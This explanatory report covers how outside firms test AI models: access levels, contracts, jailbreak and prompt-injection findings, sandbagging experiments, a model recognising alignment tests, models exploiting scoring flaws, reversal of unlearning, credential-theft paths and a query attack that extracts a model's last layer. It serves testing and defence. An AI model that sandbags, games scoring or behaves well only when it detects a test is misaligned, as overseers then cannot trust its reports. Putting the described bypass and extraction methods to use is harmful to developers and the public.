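# Trust and access when outside firms carry out adversarial testing of AI models

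## What do outside testers of AI models do, and what must they be given?

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI model misbehave, fail or reveal dangerous abilities, to find its weaknesses. Developers, the companies that train models and control access to them, do much of this work with their own staff. They also use outside testers, people or organisations separate from the developer, which the industry often calls third-party evaluators or assessors. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has given independent organisations access to early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also use outside testers.

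A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so the developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers. Customers send prompts to an endpoint, the network address for querying the model, and show that they are allowed to use it with a credential, such as a password, key or token. Someone who tests a model before its release needs a private endpoint, which serves unreleased models, and a credential for it.

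How much testers can see beyond the model's answers varies widely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the tester's own examples. White-box access opens everything: the weights, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes, the training data and the developer's internal documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside tests so far have queried a model through an interface, which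 puts them towards the black-box end.

### Who the testers are, and why developers want them

The field is small, and its members have little in common beyond the work:

- Irregular, a commercial security firm known until 2025 as Pattern Labs, tests how well models can hack.
- Gray Swan, another security company, runs public contests in which people compete to break models' safeguards.
- Scale AI sells training data to developers and offers adversarial testing alongside it.
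- METR, an American non-profit, measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete without help.
- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and since 2025 has concentrated on national security.
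- Individual experts work on contract, for example through the Red Teaming Network that OpenAI (2025) maintains for specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.
- Bounty hunters attack the public product and collect a payment for each flaw that qualifies. For one kind of attack, in which hostile text takes over a user's AI agent, OpenAI accepts a report only if the attack works at least half the time.

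Developers know their own models better than outside testers do, but the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, gives three reasons to use outsiders: they can confirm a developer's safety claims, apply their own methods, and supply expertise that the developer lacks. Independence probably matters most. Hurel and colleagues point out that a developer under commercial pressure may have blind spots despite good intentions. There is some evidence that outsiders find what insiders miss. Charnock and colleagues recount that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI likewise attributes concrete improvements in its systems to the work of US CAISI and UK AISI.

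Some tests need computing infrastructure that few outsiders have, which weakens the argument that outside testers add capacity. OpenAI ran its own experiments to find out how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm. It asked outsiders to criticise the method and results over several weeks, and changed the procedure in response.

### From contract to report

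At the start of an engagement, the two sides agree on which model the tester will examine, for what risks and for how long, and the tester signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contract. Under the contract, both the outputs of an unreleased model and the work the tester produces with that model count as OpenAI's confidential information. The tester may use that work for non-commercial research and publication only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI offers all such testers payment, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline it. No payment depends on the result of the testing.

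Hacking tests require further agreement because the model will be attacking something. They take place in a test environment, a set of computers and networks that should not connect to real systems unless the parties have agreed to it. In the summer of 2026, models being tested at outside organisations nevertheless reached real systems. OpenAI (2026) then committed to reviewing how it agrees the scope of a test, decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop. It also promised clearer rules on whom a tester must notify when something goes wrong.

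The tester's staff then receive credentials for a private endpoint, which serves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model saved during training. For o3, a 2025 model, OpenAI gave METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025). Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the last checkpoint, shortly before release. Testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that they sometimes had days to work where they had once had weeks, and that several testing organisations often had to share a single endpoint with a cap on its use.

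Testers often also ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version without some or all of the public version's refusals, filters or monitoring. The developer can switch off the filters, which are separate programs that look for dangerous material and block it, but the model may still refuse requests because it was trained to. To remove those refusals, the developer trains a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, however harmful. This version has its own weights and would be more useful to a criminal than the public version.

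Testers now do most of their work by putting the model in a harness, software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake, rather than by conversing with it. Results depend heavily on the harness and on how long the model may run. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a set of UK AISI hacking tests in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a usage cap on the endpoint can make a model look weaker than it is.

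Testers must also read what the model did, since a score alone can make it look more or less capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Its staff then reviewed the runs by hand, threw out the successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring, and cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

Testers' findings go to the developer first. OpenAI checks a tester's report for confidentiality and accuracy, and usually publishes a summary in the system card, the document released with a new model. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published longer reports after this review. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September 2026 OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before testers make them public. The request is reasonable for a working attack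 on a live product, and security researchers have long accepted similar delays, but it also leaves the developer with some control over when bad news appears.

Last, the developer ends the tester's access. An account that stays active after the contract ends gives an intruder an unmonitored way in. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, a termination checklist, a search for dormant accounts, and a contract that requires the tester to destroy the data it holds.

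In 2026 a new kind of engagement appeared, in which testers work inside the developer's offices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces four organisations that will do this: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that it secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

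### What each kind of test needs

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do if safeguards didn't restrict it, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a network. Testers need a version of the model with reduced safeguards because a refusal doesn't show whether the model is capable of the task. They usually test hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a secret hidden on another machine.

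Testers may also need dangerous material of their own. Chris Canal, who runs the commercial testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Having that information would make a testing firm a target for theft even if it held no AI model.

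Safeguard tests, by contrast, need every protection in place, because they check whether an attacker can get past what the developer intends to ship. The tester also needs a list of requests the model should refuse, and enough time to attack as a determined criminal would. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single method of attack that drew forbidden hacking content from the model for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They had built a harness to carry the attack from one step to the next. A tester who only typed in hostile questions might have missed it and reported that the safeguards held.

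Other tests look for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, cheating, or performing badly on purpose. They examine what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. The most useful asset for these tests is the reasoning trace, the record of the model's intermediate reasoning, which OpenAI has shared with METR and Apollo Research since GPT-5. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5, it led the model to understand that a high score might cause its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, which is encouraging on its own. But in 52% of those runs, the traces contained clear signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison runs. Its good conduct may therefore be weaker evidence of how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test.

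Finally, some tests measure how much the model helps a person who means harm. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a helpful-only model and had them work through scenarios they had devised. The experts then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The scores for novices are expert judgements, not measurements of what novices achieved. Tests of this kind also give more people access to the least restricted version of a model, and the developer has to trust each of them.

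### Trust in both directions

The developer must hand unreleased models, working attacks and sometimes model internals to people it does not employ and whose computers it does not run. A careless tester can do as much damage as a dishonest one, and there is no agreed way to tell a good tester from a bad one. At a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming at OpenAI, raised the lack of any clear framework for deciding which testers to trust, and in what areas.

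Testers have to trust the developer in turn. With black-box access, they cannot easily confirm that they are testing the model the public will get, or that nobody has adjusted it since. They depend on the developer for time, computing and permission to publish, and in most cases the developer has no obligation to invite them. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, "You have to stay on their good side," and attributed the short deadlines and capped endpoints to this dependence.

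Contracts can also give testers less access than a company promised. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that independent testers would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported criticism of the programme that followed in November. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that testers can ask to speak to more of its staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

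The public has to rely on the developer and the tester without being able to check either. When readers see in a system card that an outside tester found no serious danger, they usually cannot tell whether this is because the model is safe, the model refused the questions, the tester ran out of time, or the tester hoped to be invited back.

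## How much access does a rigorous test need?

Querying a model can prove that it has a dangerous ability, but can't easily prove that it lacks one, because testers may have missed a prompt that works. Before a release, developers mostly want outside testers to confirm that such abilities are absent. The access testers need depends on the claim they are checking. To check whether a product's safeguards hold, they may need little more than time, information about the safeguards and permission to keep attacking. To check whether a model lacks an ability, they should at least be able to fine-tune it. The evidence that testers need access to all of a model's internals is weaker.

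### Why querying may not be enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for white-box access. Its first argument was that there are far too many possible prompts to search. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later pointed out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Testers can try only a tiny share of them, so their results depend on how well they guess. Queries also test a product's components together, so if a filter blocks an answer, the tester learns nothing about what the model behind it would have said. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

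Casper and colleagues described three methods that need deeper access: gradient-guided attacks, inspection of the model's internals, and fine-tuning.

A gradient shows how a model's output would shift if each input number changed slightly. An attacker with gradients can work out which changes bring the model closer to a forbidden answer instead of trying changes at random. This works directly on image models because pixels are numbers. A word can't change slightly, so attacks on language models often use gradients to shortlist replacement words and then test them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be unlikely to think of them.

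With language models, testers can get some of this benefit without special access. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running the search on an open model and reusing the resulting prompt. Casper and colleagues also conceded that some black-box methods, including prompts written by hand, compete with gradient-guided ones.

Access to internals also allows latent-space attacks, which alter the numbers inside the model while it processes a prompt. Ordinary users of a closed model can't do this, but the attacks are still useful in testing because a model that withstands them will probably withstand milder ones. Che and colleagues found some support for this in the models they tested, where those vulnerable to latent-space attacks also tended to be vulnerable to attacks through prompts.

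Inspection means examining a model's internals for signs of what information it holds or what it is doing. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise something, such as deception, from the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues gave the example of a tester who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. The tester can collect only examples by querying the model. If a probe couldn't detect from the model's internals whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the tester would have better evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way.

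Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave probes a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability on tests of what it can do. Researchers from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One prepared five models, trained two of them to sandbag on some tests, and added harmless quirks, such as a habit of using double negatives, to mislead the testers on the other team. The testers had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly. Prompts failed because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a real weaker model. The probes picked out one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms over the quirks, and the testers couldn't tell which signals to trust.

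Fine-tuning has the best evidence behind it. Safety training may suppress an ability without removing it, and a little more training can bring it back. In the next phase of the experiment, the testers got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. The testers still classified only two of the five models correctly, because fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models as well. Fine-tuning is therefore better for measuring what a model can do than for detecting sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it to remove any sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities. Their result may overstate how well this works, because they had trained the models to sandbag unless the prompt contained a password. Full performance might be harder to restore in a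 model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these arguments into a scale that developers and testers could use in negotiations. Its three access levels, AL1 to AL3, are matched to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level covers access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, and includes everything in the level below.

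| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to checkpoints and helpful-only versions; reasoning traces; filters on or off | Dangerous topics in the training data; the product's standing instructions and tools; how the safeguards work and perform; brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; control over how the model picks each token; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests; the settings and data connections the product uses | At least 20 business days |
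| AL3 | All internal activity and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal the tester defines; direct access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

AL1 testers are less likely to mistake a model's refusal for inability if they have access to its reasoning traces and a helpful-only version. Time matters too. Charnock and colleagues judge that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

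At AL2, testers can bring back suppressed abilities by fine-tuning. They can also find rare answers more easily. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asks 100 times will almost certainly miss it, but one who can see the token probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is.

AL3 adds gradient-guided attacks, probes and transcripts of the developer's tests. With the transcripts, a tester can see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

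Casper and colleagues classified fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues later placed its ordinary form at AL2. The later classification seems right, because a developer can offer fine-tuning through an endpoint and keep the weights on its own servers. OpenAI was already selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 this way when Casper and colleagues' paper appeared.

More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave may be very hard to find by querying the model, even for a tester who has seen all the training data. A large set of internal documents is of little use to a tester who has only three days. Charnock and colleagues based their proposed access levels on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, and did not measure how many dangers testers miss at each level.

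### One test at all three levels

A developer might say it has removed knowledge of dangerous biology from a model through unlearning, which is training meant to erase a subject. Che and colleagues set up such a case with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The original model correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. After unlearning with one of the most successful methods, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

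A tester at AL1 would ask the questions, see the 26% score and try to get round the unlearning with prompts. The best of five prompt attacks raised the score only to 28%. Even that may overstate what an AL1 tester could achieve, since two of the five attacks use gradients, which an AL1 tester doesn't have. A helpful-only version might not help either, because if the developer had applied the unlearning to it as well, it would answer willingly but get the answers wrong. The tester would know from the developer's list of training topics that the model had once seen the material, but would probably report that the knowledge was gone.

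At AL2, however, the best attack that tampered with the model itself raised the score to 66%, almost back to its original level. Che and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods. Fine-tuning on at most 128 examples, in no more than 16 training steps, recovered over 30 percentage points for every method that had left the model generally usable. For six of the eight, a single step on 64 examples recovered over 25 points. That little training could hardly teach a model the subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. One method resisted fine-tuning, but it had also badly damaged the model's ability to write.

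An AL3 tester could then examine how easily someone might reach the surviving knowledge with a prompt. The developer of a closed model may care more about this than about what fine-tuning reveals, because users often can't fine-tune the model as they like. In the experiment, adding tampering attacks to the prompt attacks used as predictors gave better predictions of how well the strongest prompt attacks would do. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain was useful but modest, and fine-tuning at AL2 had already settled whether the knowledge was there.

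On 64 of 65 versions of one small model, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. It did at least as well as a set of private attacks from UK AISI on 60 of the 65. A large closed model may behave differently. Fine-tuning can also require far more computing than it did here, as in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, so an AL2 tester without a large computing budget might find less than a well-funded attacker would.

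### Access beyond the model

Some problems are much easier to find in a model's training data than in its answers. Casper and colleagues call access to a developer's data, code, documents and test results "outside-the-box" access. They cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compiled a long table of what an auditor might ask for. Apart from the model itself and public documents, it includes:

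- Training records: the model's design, its training procedure, its earlier checkpoints and logs of the computing power used. An auditor who compares those logs with the training runs the company has declared may find a model it didn't mention.
- The company's own tests, with the prompts, scoring rules and outputs. An auditor can rerun a sample to see whether the company picked out its best results.
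- System logs and monitoring tools, which show how the product behaves with real users.
- Board minutes, decision logs, approval emails, incident reports and statements signed by managers.
- Staff, from executives to the people who run a given process, through interviews, casual conversation and attendance at meetings. They can say whether anyone follows the written policy.
- Complaints from users and letters from outside researchers.

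Such broad access is meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction error, which is testing one part of a system and drawing a conclusion about the whole. A model may pass every test while the company runs a more dangerous one internally, or releases a product with a misconfigured filter.

They also propose four assurance levels, which grade how far an outsider can rely on an audit of a company. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months, relies mostly on queries and the company's own statements, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. It can find abilities that show up in standard tests, but not those that need sophisticated methods to bring out, and it can't establish whether staff follow the documented procedures. At the next level, auditors spend months or more interviewing staff, sampling logs and repeating some of the company's tests, for perhaps $1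 million or more. That should expose sloppy work and selective reporting, but not determined concealment. The top two levels would need continuous access and several million dollars a year. As of January 2026, they considered one of these levels very difficult to achieve and the other infeasible.

The authors call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

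### What testers get in practice

Testing time varies widely in published accounts. More than 100 outside testers worked on successive snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its release in 2024, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In 2025, outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is about a quarter of the 20 business days that the EU code considers appropriate for most tests. Apollo was concerned that the low rate of deception it measured in Sonnet 4.5 might partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues think that full reports and transcripts of the developer's own tests could help settle such doubts.

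Testers usually get much less than that. OpenAI, for example, once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside testers had white-box access to a closed model. When testers worked inside developers' offices later that year, their access to staff and documents widened more than their access to weights.

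UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 went unusually deep. From May to August its staff attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what it gave them:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- helpful-only versions of the models
- its internal policy on biological misuse
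- the reasoning traces of the models that monitor conversations for misuse
- the option to switch off individual protections.

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could continue after an attack set off an alarm. The two sides met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to changes in the product, others to further training of the filters. By the end, getting past all the protections took sophisticated techniques, and developing such an attack set off many alarms. OpenAI's list doesn't include weights, gradients or fine-tuning, so the gains seem to have come from information, time and repeated contact.

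US CAISI needed less access to test ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. It used early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made them harmless. It then combined the flaws with hostile text that hijacked the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

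These details come from OpenAI, which has reason to present the work as a success. The UK AI Security Institute has confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has confirmed that the work led to security improvements. OpenAI continued the arrangement in 2026 by giving CAISI and the UK institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work.

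### When deeper access adds little

CAISI's result supports the view that testers can find serious flaws without seeing a model's internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages: it works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves. With a probe, someone still has to work out what the signal means for users. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, are more critical and compare most black-box testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. That comparison is unfair to many of the tests. A capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, tests whether the model can find a hidden secret and doesn't rely on asking it whether it can hack.

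Deep access may also exaggerate the danger to the public. OpenAI notes that real attackers would have lacked UK AISI's tools, information and freedom from bans, and would have found some of the same failures much harder to discover. This is a fair point about a closed product on the day of its release, but it is less reassuring over time, because attackers keep trying after the test ends and someone may steal the weights.

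More access doesn't guarantee better findings. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid disclosing them. They then gave an AI investigator different tools and measured how often at least one of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% and needed only black-box access. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the model under test to continue. Tools that used the model's internals helped a little on the easiest models and made results slightly worse on those with the strongest training against disclosure. Some produced false leads. In other cases the investigator had good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

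This doesn't quite show that a chat window is enough. The three best tools all relied on unusual kinds of query that a developer would have to allow, such as writing the start of the model's reply or dropping the chat format. The investigator was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more skilled one might make better use of internals. The human testers in Taylor and colleagues' experiment did get more from probes than from prompts. They still misjudged most of the models, so in both studies, both limited access and limited ability to interpret the evidence held the testers back.

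Deeper access also takes up the developer's staff time. OpenAI had to build special configurations for UK AISI and make its engineers available for regular meetings. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may have few people who know how to set up such access safely, and they may be busy. They suggest using standard terms to shorten negotiations and having one employee coordinate each test. A longer test can also delay a release, or leave the tester with an outdated model if the developer keeps changing it. OpenAI kept sending UK AISI new prototypes, which partly avoided the problem of outdated models but took months of work on both sides.

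## What can go wrong at each level of access?

Deeper access can make a test more informative, but it also exposes more to anyone who steals a tester's credentials or abuses a tester's position. Hurel and colleagues found no accepted framework that linked kinds of access to their security risks, so they set out to build one for RUSI. They based it mainly on three online workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including testers, cybersecurity specialists and staff of AI developers. Google, which develops models and admits outside testers, supported the project, and the study carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's.

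The study covers closed models and the harm people cause, whether on purpose or by mistake. It doesn't rate the risk that a model misbehaves on its own, such as by breaking out of its test environment.

### Seven risks and an outcome

Hurel and colleagues define seven categories of risk:

- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy of the model, either by copying the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.
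- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model itself, for example by tampering with its training data or planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.
- Safety bypass: someone gets past the safeguards with a carefully written prompt, or with instructions hidden in a document that the model reads.
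- Accidental exposure: sensitive material gets out through a mistake, with no attacker involved.
- Credential compromise: someone steals a tester's password, key or token and uses it.
- Access persistence: a tester's access stays open after the work has ended, and someone exploits it.

They also include weaponisation, which means using a model's abilities to cause real harm, such as by automating a cyberattack. They rate it alongside the other seven, although they treat it as a possible outcome of those seven.

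Manipulation and safety bypass can both result in a model answering harmful requests. A bypass leaves the model unchanged and ends with the session, but manipulation changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

### What the ratings mean

The study's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main mechanism, and low means its contribution is indirect or limited.

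A high rating therefore doesn't mean that an attack is likely or would do great damage. For example, safety bypass through queries and theft through reading internals both rate high, even though a bypass may give an attacker one useful conversation and stolen weights give them the model permanently.

These are the ratings for three of the matrix's eight kinds of access:

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Writing to internals |
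|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | n/a |
| Model manipulation | n/a | n/a | High |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | n/a | High |

An attacker with only query access can bypass the model's safety measures by trying a prompt, seeing what the model refuses and trying again. The attacker can also use queries to distill the model, which is why the risk of theft is rated medium. Manipulation doesn't apply at this level because queries can't change the weights.

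Permission to read a model's internals makes theft much simpler, because anyone who can read all the weights can copy them. Accidents also become more serious, since one badly configured storage folder could put a file of weights online. Knowledge of the internals helps an attacker aim a safety bypass, but the rating for that risk drops to medium because the attacker can often manage without it.

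Write access to a model's internals has the most "high" risk ratings, and Hurel and colleagues consider it the riskiest kind of access. An attacker who can retrain the model can remove its refusals altogether, so they no longer need a clever prompt to get around them. They can also keep making unauthorised changes for as long as they have access.

In practice, a white-box tester may hold all three permissions at once. If we take the highest rating in each row of the table, such a tester would be a high risk in six of the eight categories.

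The matrix's ratings for write access are a problem for anyone who wants better tests, because they cover fine-tuning, the form of deeper access with the best evidence behind it. But the category is broad, ranging from fine-tuning through an endpoint to direct changes to the weights. A developer can let a tester fine-tune a separate copy and then delete it. Someone who hijacked that test might get a model with reduced safeguards for a few days, but they wouldn't have changed the model the public uses. The category for reading internals is just as broad, since it covers both a few selected activity readings and the complete weights. A developer who refused all fine-tuning because of the matrix would lose a valuable test to avoid risks that mostly come from a different kind of access. Hurel and colleagues themselves recommend that security concerns should not hold up safety-critical testing.

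### How good is the evidence?

The ratings are expert judgements informed by research and public incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect others to revise them. They also say some threats are hypothetical, and that developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell which have materialised.

Most of their examples come from outside the testing of closed models. For manipulation they cite WormGPT, a criminal chatbot whose maker claimed to have trained an open model on material about malware, and building it did not require abusing a tester's access. For reconstruction they cite an insider, a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets. Two examples do involve outsiders with permission: the leak of Meta's LLaMA model after Meta shared it with approved researchers, and a folder that an Anthropic contractor left open. The examples show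 that these things happen to AI companies, but not how often testers are the cause.

The matrix also has some inconsistencies. The study lists credential compromise among the risks of giving testers access to a model's tools and outside connections, but the matrix marks it as not applicable there. The matrix also marks access persistence as not applicable to reading internals, although a forgotten account that can read the weights would be one of the worst to leave open. The matrix is therefore more useful as a list of questions to ask about an access request than as a score for deciding whether to grant it.

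### How a small foothold grows

Stolen credentials and lingering access matter at every level because an attacker can use a minor permission to look for a better one. Hurel and colleagues describe this as a path from shallow to deep access.

An attacker could trick one of the tester's employees into giving away a token for a private endpoint. The token only allows queries, but the endpoint may serve an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. The developer may not notice the attacker's prompts, because it expects a tester to ask for dangerous things. If the developer has exempted the tester from automatic bans, as OpenAI did for UK AISI, the exemption also covers the attacker.

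The attacker then looks for wider permissions. The tester's scripts and logs may contain other keys, or an administrator may have given the account more access than the test needed. Thieves did something similar in August 2025. They used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot, to get into the customer databases that companies had connected to it, and searched the records for passwords and cloud keys.

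An attacker with permission to read the weights can copy them, and the developer can't recall the copy. An attacker who can change the model can remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor, and if the developer later releases that version, every user receives it. Access to the servers that run the model may be worse. Hurel and colleagues rate its risk as high for both stolen credentials and lingering access, and describe it as the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke.

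This path is plausible, but the study includes no case in which an attacker completed it through an AI tester. Each step also needs a connection between systems. If the tester's account has no route to the weights, the attacker can only use the account to chat with the model. That could still do harm, especially if the model is helpful-only, but far less than stealing a copy of the weights.

### Stealing a layer through queries

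Even an attacker with only query access can sometimes learn part of a model's weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this on OpenAI's models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

A language model turns a prompt into a list of *h* numbers. Its last layer, a grid of weights called *W*, converts them into *l* scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The scores determine how likely each token is to come next. The model's width, *h*, is usually a few thousand, while *l* may be 100,000. So the *l* scores can vary in only *h* independent ways.

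Once an attacker has collected a model's scores for *h* random prompts, where *h* is the model's width, each new list of scores is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The attacker can therefore find *h* by seeing when this starts. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047. The same calculation also recovers the last layer's weights, *W*, but only multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix.

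OpenAI's interface gave the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice. They knew the size of the bias, so they could correct for it and work out how each token's real score compared with that of the first choice. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens this way takes about 25,000 queries for a single prompt, but each query is small and cheap.

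Researchers recovered the whole last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the layer's width, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the whole last layer of these two versions would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several ways to do this, such as adding noise to the scores or refusing requests that combined a bias with token probabilities. Without that combination, the attack costs about ten times as much. The attack recovered only one layer of the model, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to the others.

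The attack is still relevant to testers because AL2 access includes token probabilities. If a tester's endpoint returned the probability of every token, a few thousand prompts might achieve what took Carlini and colleagues millions of queries. The attack would expose only one layer of the model, so it is a weak reason to withhold the probabilities. However, a fix to the public interface may not protect the private one.

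### Distillation in 2026

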